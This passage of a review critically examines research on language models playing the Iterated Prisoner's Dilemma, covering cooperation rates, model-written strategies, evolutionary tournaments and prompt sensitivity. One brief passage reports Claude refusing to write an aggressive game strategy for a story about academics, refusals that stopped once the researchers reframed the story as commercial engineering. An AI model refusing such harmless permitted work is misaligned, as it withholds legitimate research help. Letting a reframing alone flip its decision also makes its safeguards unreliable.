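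But the model's reasoning often went wrong. In almost half of the rounds against Tit for Tat, it ended up misidentifying its opponent, and in 94.6% of those rounds it had identified the opponent correctly earlier in the text. As mutual defections accumulated, the model increasingly misidentified Tit for Tat as a constant defector and kept defecting. Not all of these mistakes were errors of reasoning, because the prompt showed only the last ten rounds, and after ten mutual defections the two opponents look the same.

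Das and Dube also found signs of ideas such as exploitation in the model's internal activity well before it wrote them down, and sometimes when it never wrote them down. The written reasoning therefore influenced this model's moves but was not a full account of them. Whether this holds for larger models is unclear.

Reasoning can make a model rely more on recall. In *Impact of Task Phrasing on Presumptions in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4o never defected with the original payoffs. When the researchers flipped the payoffs, it defected 70% of the time if it answered directly, but only 35% if it reasoned first. In its reasoning, it recognised the Prisoner's Dilemma and replaced some of the prompt's payoffs with the familiar ones, so a model can reason carefully while relying on a partly remembered game.

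### Twenty-five models, but different opponents

Affonso tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games, including auctions, bargaining and several versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Most matches lasted ten rounds, and the prompt stated the length and used neutral letters for the moves. Averaged over ten of the games, cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Only four of those ten games are versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma, though Affonso sometimes labels the averages as Prisoner's Dilemma rates. The others include public goods games and a problem about whether to visit a crowded bar.

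Sixteen mostly smaller models played each other, copies of themselves, and scripts. Each pairing played five matches of each game. The nine frontier models played only scripts, once each. Thirteen of the scripts were for the Prisoner's Dilemma, including Tit for Tat and Grim Trigger.

Affonso's counts show how often each model's opponents had cooperated in the previous round, and how often the model cooperated after they cooperated and after they defected. The last column below is a rough correction for differences in how often opponents cooperated. It averages the model's two rates to estimate how often it would cooperate if its opponents cooperated half the time.

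| Model | Reported rate | Opponents' cooperation | After opponent cooperates | After opponent defects | Estimate at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5% | 72% | 92.8% | 4.5% | 49% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.8% | 62% | 83.6% | 0.3% | 42% |
| GPT-4o mini | 50.3% | 56% | 67.2% | 18.3% | 43% |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.4% | 66% | 64.8% | 4.8% | 35% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 39.8% | 50% | 68.5% | 5.1% | 37% |
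| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5% | 31% | 2.1% | 1.0% | 2% |

Correcting for opponents' behavior shrinks the gap in cooperation between Claude Opus 4.6 and the cheaper Claude Haiku 4.5 from 32 percentage points to 12. This probably overcorrects, because a cooperative player also makes reactive opponents more cooperative. The correction also leaves out opening moves. Still, much of the apparent difference between frontier and smaller models could come from their opponents. GPT-5 Nano, however, hardly cooperated with anyone.

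Trends across generations are more reliable where the models played under the same conditions. Among OpenAI's "Mini" models, cooperation fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o mini to 38.5% for GPT-4.1 Mini and 6.3% for GPT-5 Mini. Among Google's "Flash" models, it rose from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 28.5% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 56.8% for Gemini 3 Flash. The larger models fit these trends less well. GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time, and Gemini 3.1 Pro 35.7%, down from 56.2% for Gemini 3 Pro.

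GPT-5 Mini's defection rate was 93.7%, less than double GPT-4o mini's 49.7%. Affonso warns that a company moving from GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 Mini would get a model that defects 33 times more often, but that figure is the fall in cooperation between GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 Nano.

The claim that the developer is the best predictor of cooperation may be too strong, since the cooperation rates of OpenAI's models alone range from 1.5% to 53.7%. Extra reasoning made little difference to the average rate in two direct comparisons. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 39.8% of the time without its thinking mode and 39.3% with it, while Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 28.5% of the time without thinking and 26.5% with it.

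### The last round and the "grudge-holders"

The frontier models differed most clearly in the last round. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 54% of ninth rounds and in no tenth rounds. GPT-4.1's cooperation rate fell from 47% to 1.5%, while Claude Opus 4.6's barely changed, going from 56% to 57%. Affonso suggests that Anthropic's models value cooperation for its own sake, but concedes that they may not have applied backward induction. Recognizing that no round follows is enough to justify defecting in the last round, however, without the full backward induction argument. Anthropic's models also differed from each other, with Claude Sonnet 4.5's cooperation rate falling from 61% to 32%.

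Affonso also sorts models by how they respond to an opponent's last move. "Strict reciprocators" cooperate more than 60% of the time after an opponent cooperates and less than 10% of the time after an opponent defects. "Grudge-holders" also cooperate more than 60% of the time after cooperation, but less than 3% of the time after defection. Most of Anthropic's models are strict reciprocators, and the Gemini 3 models are grudge-holders, a group Affonso compares to Grim Trigger.

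By these thresholds, however, Tit for Tat would also be a grudge-holder. Affonso's figures can't distinguish it from Grim Trigger, because they combine P(C|DC) with P(C|CC). The difference between grudge-holders and strict reciprocators can also be only a few moves. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated after about 5 of 181 defections, and Claude Opus 4.5, a strict reciprocator, after about 7 of 172. Affonso also lists GPT-4.1 as a strict reciprocator, although its cooperation rate after defections, 1.5%, is below the threshold.

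Gemini 3 Flash may have played something closer to Tit for Tat than to Grim Trigger. A player that followed Tit for Tat but always defected in the last round would cooperate after about 89% of its opponent's cooperative moves, and Gemini 3 Flash did so after 83.6%. Grim Trigger's rate should be much lower against opponents that defect occasionally, because it never cooperates again after a defection. Only the separate rate of cooperation after DC could show which strategy the model's play was closer to.

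### A tournament with 240 classic strategies

*Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani, 2025) describes a tournament in which language models played against 240 classic strategies. Matches either lasted 50 rounds or had a 5% chance of ending after each round, and each pairing played 20 matches. The paper reports that the models did at least as well as the best classic strategies and were nice, retaliatory and generous.

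This result is hard to rely on because Singh and colleagues do not name the models or include them in their table of behavioural measures. They also emphasise matches won, which is a poor measure of success, since Tit for Tat has won tournaments even though it can never outscore its opponent in a match.

The comparison with people is weaker still. It had ten participants, who played against a fixed strategy, an opponent that switched strategy midway, and a model. Singh and colleagues write in the introduction that the models adapted more slowly than people, but in the results table the models adapted in 3.7 rounds and people in 5.4. They also write that people stayed more cooperative after the switch, but in the table people cooperated 62.3% of the time and the models 66.8%.

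Some of the payoffs look impossible as well. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a player that cooperates 81.4% of the time can average at most 3.37 points a round, even if its opponent always cooperates. The table lists 4.25 for a model with that cooperation rate. Either those payoffs are in some other unit or one of the reported figures is wrong.

### Teams and newer models

*Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents* (Tonini and Galke, 2025) compared three set-ups in which six copies of the same small model played each other: individual play, matches only against a rival team, and matches against both teammates and rivals. Two of the three models tested, Qwen3 and Phi-4, cooperated most in the last set-up. Tonini and Galke link this result to a theory that the combination of repeated interaction and competition between groups produces human cooperation.

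A simpler explanation for at least part of the effect is that the prompt in that set-up told players to seek a high score for their group as well as for themselves. Two teammates together earn 6 points if both cooperate, 5 if one defects and 2 if both defect. Cooperating with a teammate is therefore always better for the group's score, so a player pursuing that score faces no dilemma.

Several studies with other designs have tested more recent models. The forum post *LLMs play prisoner's Dilemma* describes about 10,000 games between more than 100 models, or only about two games per pair. In these games, larger models defected less than smaller ones from the same series. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026), models including Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 cooperated more with generous opponents than with extortionist ones. *Towards Predictive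 Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, by Za, Panos and Čuhel, reports marked differences in forgiveness and exploitation among seven frontier models.

The newest models have apparently not yet played in a published Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma tournament. *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (2026) tested Claude Fable 5.1 in a different task, where its choices affected whether another AI instance could continue. Making its actions public had little effect on what it did, which suggests that it was not cooperating mainly to protect its reputation. *GENSTRAT* (2026) included GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash in a tournament, but it used 50 newly generated games. The models had no memory of earlier deals and did not know who their opponents were, so they could not punish or forgive an opponent for what it did in an earlier deal.

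## Tournaments between strategies that models write or state

Axelrod's entrants wrote their programs in advance and could not intervene during a match. Some researchers now have a language model write a whole strategy in advance too, or state its move in each possible situation, and a program then plays the matches. The researchers can read the strategy before the matches and run thousands of rounds without prompting the model again.

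### Aggressive, cooperative and neutral programs

In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet write strategies with an aggressive, a cooperative or a neutral attitude. One prompt described the game directly. With a second, the model also criticised and rewrote its strategy. With a third, the model planned for a story that hid the game, such as a trade negotiation, and then adapted its plan to the game itself. Each model wrote 25 strategies for each combination of prompt and attitude, and GPT-4o turned them all into Python code. Matches lasted 1,000 rounds with the usual payoffs. In some tournaments, each move had a 10% chance of being flipped.

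Claude often refused to write an aggressive strategy for a story about academics deciding whether to share their findings. The refusals stopped when the researchers moved the story to commercial engineering.

The cooperative and neutral programs played almost identically. Most cooperated first and then followed something close to Tit for Tat, while the aggressive programs usually defected first. Against 11 classic strategies, the cooperative and neutral programs scored well and the aggressive ones scored poorly.

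Willis and colleagues then let the attitudes compete in a Moran process, a model of selection in a small population. Each of 12 players has an attitude and uses a random program with that attitude in each match. After all the players have played each other, the simulation copies one player, favouring high scorers, and the copy replaces a random player. This repeats until all 12 share one attitude.

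If attitudes had no effect on scores, the share of runs in which each attitude took over would match its share of the starting players. An aggressive takeover in 60% of runs is therefore below the expected rate if two thirds of the players started out aggressive, and well above it if only a third did.

The payoffs of GPT-4o's programs from the direct prompt show why the starting mix of players matters. Aggressive programs averaged 1.81 points a round against each other, 2.09 against cooperative programs and 2.26 against neutral ones. Cooperative programs averaged 1.55 against aggressive programs and about 3 against cooperative and neutral ones. In a population with four players of each attitude, an aggressive player therefore averages 2.08 points a round over its 11 matches, and a cooperative player averages 2.47. Aggression took over in only 14% of these runs. With eight aggressive players,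 two cooperative and two neutral, both averages are 1.94, and aggression took over in 66% of runs, almost exactly its starting share of two-thirds.

### Two repetitions with newer models

Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) repeated the experiment in May with GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two Google models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash, using 500 runs per condition instead of 100. In August, *Not a Monolith* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026) did the same with four Chinese models: DeepSeek V4 Pro, Qwen3-Max, Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5.1. The table shows how often aggression took over, as a range across each study's combinations of model and prompt.

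| Study | From 33%, no errors | From 33%, errors | From 67%, no errors | From 67%, errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Willis and colleagues | 4–19% | 15–37% | 35–66% | 41–63% |
| Zúñiga Bolívar, May | 2–27% | 14–40% | 12–65% | 52–77% |
| Zúñiga Bolívar, August | 1–23% | 25–44% | 17–70% | 55–80% |

Without errors, aggression finished below its starting share in 59 of 60 cases. The highest final share in the May study was 77%, for Gemini 2.5 Flash with the story prompt, but aggression had started at 67% and the moves contained errors. With the direct prompt, a balanced start and no errors, aggression by the same model's programs fell from 33% to 2%. Zúñiga Bolívar counts two cases that ended above 67%. The results table has a third, at 70%, though that is within sampling error of the starting share.

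The May study's main result is that cooperative programs took over most often in 10 of 12 error-free cases with a balanced start, and neutral programs did in the other two. Cooperative and neutral programs play so similarly that which of them wins is largely luck, so this count means less than it seems to. In the August study the count was 6 of 12, but it rose to 9 when a different model converted a tenth of the strategies into code. The same change moved the share of aggressive takeovers by at most 4 percentage points, so that share is the better measure.

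### What random errors do

Errors made aggressive takeovers more common in all 30 cases with a balanced start. Willis and colleagues suggest that errors hide aggression, because a player can't tell whether an opponent defected on purpose. A simpler explanation, which their scores support, is that errors hurt cooperators most. With the direct prompt, errors lowered the score for pairs of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's cooperative programs from 2.99 points a round to 2.07. Pairs of its aggressive programs cooperated little to begin with, so their score fell only from 1.56 to 1.51.

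When two Tit for Tat players make random errors, each error starts a new round of retaliation, which another error may end. In the long run all four outcomes are equally common, so each player averages (3 + 0 + 5 + 1)/4 = 2.25 points. Two players that always tried to cooperate would average 2.89. Claude's cooperative programs therefore handled errors worse than Tit for Tat, while GPT-4o's did better, at 2.62. Claude's average rose to 2.51 with the story prompt, so the weakness came partly from how the researchers had posed the problem.

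### Skill at aggression is not a taste for it

Asking a model to write an aggressive strategy tests how well it can write one, but gives little evidence of how it would play without that instruction. GPT-5.4 Mini's aggressive programs from the direct prompt almost always defected. They earned only 1.08 points a round against cooperative programs, and aggression took over in 2% of balanced, error-free runs. Gemini 3.1 Pro's aggressive programs cooperated with cooperative ones in 63% of rounds, earned 2.40 points a round and took over in 14% of runs. Gemini therefore looks more aggressive by takeover rate, although its aggressive programs cooperated far more.

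The neutral programs better indicate a model's inclination. In the May study, three of the models wrote neutral programs that cooperated with each other in practically every round. GPT-5.4 Mini's did so in 88% of rounds, the lowest of the four, yet Zúñiga Bolívar calls it the most cooperative model because aggression rarely took over.

Self-criticism improved the aggressive programs in a similar way. Claude Sonnet 4.6's aggressive programs raised their average score against each other from 1.00 to 2.43 points a round, and their takeovers from a balanced start rose from 2% to 23%. Willis and colleagues, who saw the same tendency in GPT-4o, warn that this could be dangerous. But the programs improved mainly by cooperating more, so a population they take over is also much better off.

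Zúñiga Bolívar concludes that a model's developer predicts the outcome better than anything else. Testing only one model each from Anthropic and OpenAI makes this hard to establish, and the prompt also mattered a great deal. When aggressive programs started in the majority and there were no errors, Gemini 2.5 Flash's aggressive programs took over in 24% of runs with the direct prompt and 65% with the story. Each developer's own model also wrote the code, so some of the differences could come from coding ability.

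The August study removed that problem by having GPT-5.4 Mini convert every strategy. The Chinese models still differed, with aggressive takeovers ranging from 1% for Qwen to 9% for DeepSeek under the direct prompt. With errors, Qwen's figure rose from 1% to 44%, the highest in the study for a balanced start. Zúñiga Bolívar groups Qwen with Kimi as resistant to takeover, but for Qwen this holds only without errors.

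### Worse outcomes in larger groups

A later study, *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), seems to contradict these results. It reports that newer models produce worse collective outcomes than older ones when users tell them to be exploitative. However, its games have 4 to 256 players. In one of them, a player gives up 1 point to produce 2 points, which are split equally among the whole group. In a group of 64, the contributor gets back only 0.03 points. A player also cannot punish one free rider by withholding a contribution without hurting everyone else. Tit for Tat works in a two-player match because the punishment affects only the player who defected.

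The comparison between older and newer models also partly measures how well they follow instructions. In a game about a shared resource, groups made up mostly of exploitative programs did better when the older Mistral 7B wrote the programs than when Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash or GPT-5 Mini did. But Mistral's exploitative programs hardly differed from the ones it wrote when told to serve the group, while the newer models followed the instruction. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also followed it in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where the aggressive programs it wrote from the direct prompt never cooperated with each other. The two sets of results are therefore compatible. Aggression did badly in the two-player game because cooperative programs could retaliate against it.

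### Asking for a move after every outcome

Pal and colleagues did not assign their models an attitude in the main experiment. The models' answers to neutrally worded questions, 50 for each situation, give these strategies.

| Model | Opening move | After CC | After CD | After DC | After DD | Closest known strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | Forgiver |
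| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.42 | Between Grim Trigger and Win-Stay Lose-Shift |
| GPT-4o | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | Grim Trigger |
| GPT-5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.54 | 1.00 | Between Win-Stay Lose-Shift and Forgiver |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.26 | 0.98 | 0.56 | A generous Tit for Tat |

Forgiver defects once after an opponent exploits it and then cooperates again, whatever the opponent did in the meantime. Many of the values are exactly 0 or 1 because the researchers chose settings that make a model's answers nearly repeatable. Fifty identical answers therefore show that a model responds consistently to one wording, but they are weak evidence of how it would respond to another.

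All five models always cooperated after mutual cooperation. They differed mostly in what they did after a defection, especially after DC, when GPT-4o never cooperated and Claude always did.

### How a defector exploits Claude's strategy

When Claude's strategy plays an opponent that always defects, it cooperates in round one and scores 0, while the defector scores 5. It then defects, and both score 1. After mutual defection it cooperates again, and the cycle repeats. Claude's strategy averages 0.5 points a round and the defector averages 3, the same as the defector would have earned from mutual cooperation.

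In an endless match, then, the defector gains nothing. Pal and colleagues accordingly count Claude's strategy as an equilibrium: no opponent can earn more against it than a copy of it would. But if the match continues with probability d, the defector benefits from getting its 5 points first. Defecting throughout is worth

5 + d + 5d² + d³ + … = (5 + d)/(1 − d²),

while cooperating throughout is worth

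3/(1 − d) = (3 + 3d)/(1 − d²).

The difference is 2/(1 + d), which is positive for every d. Any chance of the match ending therefore makes defection the better plan, and the strategy stops being an equilibrium. With a 1% chance of ending, defection raises the defector's expected score only from 300 to about 301 points, but it cuts the score of Claude's strategy from 300 to about 50.

For other payoffs, cooperating with Forgiver is at least as good as defecting when

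d ≥ (T − R)/(R − P).

With 5, 3 and 1 the right-hand side is exactly 1, so the usual payoffs happen to sit right on the boundary.

This weakness partly depends on how many past rounds the question describes. When the researchers described the last two rounds instead of one, Claude became less forgiving. Its answers imply that it would cooperate with a constant defector only every third round. The defector would then average (5 + 1 + 1)/3, or 2.33 points, and would do better by cooperating. In real matches a model usually sees more than one past round, so Claude is probably harder to exploit than its one-round strategy suggests.

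### Shorter matches and different payoffs

Pal and colleagues also tested termination probabilities of 0.01, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5. Claude gave the same answers at all four. GPT-5 adapted sensibly, cooperating less as termination became more likely: its cooperation fell from 86% to 18% after DC and from 100% to 64% after DD. The supplement lists two conflicting sets of figures for Gemini and GPT-4o. Gemini's opening cooperation falls from 98% at the lowest probability to 20% at the highest in one set and 46% in the other.

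Llama also gave almost the same answers at all four termination probabilities, but these differed from its answers in the main experiment. It cooperated after DC 49 times in 50 when no termination probability was stated, but never when one was, even if the chance of ending was only 1%. Stating a probability changed its strategy from a forgiving one to Grim Trigger.

The researchers also set R = 10, S = 0, T = 10 + x and P = x, so that defecting earns x points more than cooperating, whatever the other player does. As x rose from 1 to 9, Gemini's opening cooperation fell from 92% to 10%, and GPT-5 became less willing to cooperate after defections. Claude kept playing Forgiver. A constant defector averages 5 + x points a round against that strategy, which is more than the 10 points from mutual cooperation when x is above 5. At x = 9, the defector would average 14 points and Claude 4.5.

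In a single game with no later rounds, Claude, GPT-4o and GPT-5 always defected, Gemini cooperated 8 times in 50 and Llama cooperated every time. Llama's cooperation evidently doesn't depend on the prospect of future rounds. The results for Claude and GPT-4o are more puzzling, because both cooperated in the last round of the ten-round matches. The single-game prompt stated that no further interaction would follow, whereas in the ten-round matches the models had to work this out from the round number and may not have done so.

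### One sentence can change the strategy

Pal and colleagues then added one sentence at a time to the prompt. The table gives the closest simple strategy in each case.

| Added sentence | Claude | Gemini | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Try to get more points than the other agent | Always defect | Always defect | Always defect | Always defect | Grim Trigger |
| Exploit the other agent as much as possible | Always defect | Always defect | Always defect | Always defect | Always defect |
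| Maximize your own number of points | Always defect | Always defect | Always defect | Win-Stay Lose-Shift | Grim Trigger |
| Think about winning | Always defect | Always defect | Always defect | Grim Trigger | Grim Trigger |
| Play like a pro | Win-Stay Lose-Shift | Grim Trigger | Grim Trigger | Win-Stay Lose-Shift | Grim Trigger |
| Accumulate many points, but do not exploit | Always cooperate | Forgiver | Always cooperate | Forgiver | Forgiver |
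| Maximize your points, keep in mind the other's welfare | Forgiver | Always cooperate | Forgiver | Forgiver | Forgiver |
| Think about fair outcomes | Forgiver | Always cooperate | Forgiver | Forgiver | Forgiver |
| Be a saint | Always cooperate | Always cooperate | Always cooperate | Always cooperate | Forgiver |

Most of these changes follow the instructions in the added sentences. The most revealing sentence is "Maximize your own number of points", which added no new aim because the original prompt already defined the models' reward as their total points. Yet with it, Claude went from cooperating in every opening move to cooperating in none. Describing Claude as a forgiving player based on a single prompt is therefore risky. Akata and colleagues found GPT-4 much steadier, but they mostly varied labels, units and cover stories.

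Telling a model not to exploit others can also make it exploitable. With that sentence, Claude and GPT-4o stopped retaliating altogether.

### A round-robin without defectors

The researchers also entered the five strategies from each neutral experiment in round-robin tournaments. In 15 of these, each strategy also played a copy of itself, and in the other 15 it did not. Claude's strategy won 23 of the 30 tournaments and always finished in the top three. Pal and colleagues conclude that Forgiver succeeds among language models.

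The field was very cooperative, though. With the strategies from the main experiment, Claude, GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Llama always cooperate with one another, so their scores can differ only because Gemini defects in 18% of its opening moves. Claude's strategy does well because it soon restores cooperation, while GPT-4o's Grim Trigger never does. Adding one player that always defects would put GPT-4o ahead of Claude, because GPT-4o would score about 0.15 points a round less than Claude against Gemini but about 0.5 more against the defector.

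### Stakes and language

In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026), Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues multiplied all the payoffs by 0.1, 1 or 10. Scaling does not change how a player who wants the best score should play, because every threshold for cooperation is a ratio of payoff differences. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large played 1,800 ten-round games in English, French, Arabic, Chinese and Vietnamese. The models chose each move during play, and a trained classifier then matched their records to four strategies: Always Cooperate, Always Defect, Tit for Tat and Win-Stay Lose-Shift.

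The models defected less when more was at stake. Always Defect accounted for about 49% of GPT-4o's classified records at the lowest stakes and 21% at the highest. Claude also cooperated more, while Mistral hardly changed. Three smaller open models showed the same general pattern.

Huynh and colleagues contrast this with an evolutionary simulation in which higher stakes lead to almost universal defection. But in that simulation players copy higher scorers, and multiplying the payoffs makes them copy more reliably. The models weren't copying anyone, so there is no reason to expect the same trend in them.

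Language mattered about as much as the choice of model. The share of Always Defect ranged from 22% in English to 30% in Arabic, while by model it was 19% for Claude and 32% for GPT-4o. The researchers attribute the differences between languages to cultural associations in the training data, but they didn't test this, and small differences in wording between the translations could also explain them. They also told half of the players to be selfish and half to be cooperative, so the overall share of Always Defect partly reflects those instructions.

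The strategy labels also need some caution, because about a quarter of the classified records fitted more than one strategy, and the researchers counted each of these under every strategy it fitted. This always happens when neither side defects. The moves themselves clearly show that defection fell, but the classifier can't show how many of the cooperative players would have retaliated against a defection.
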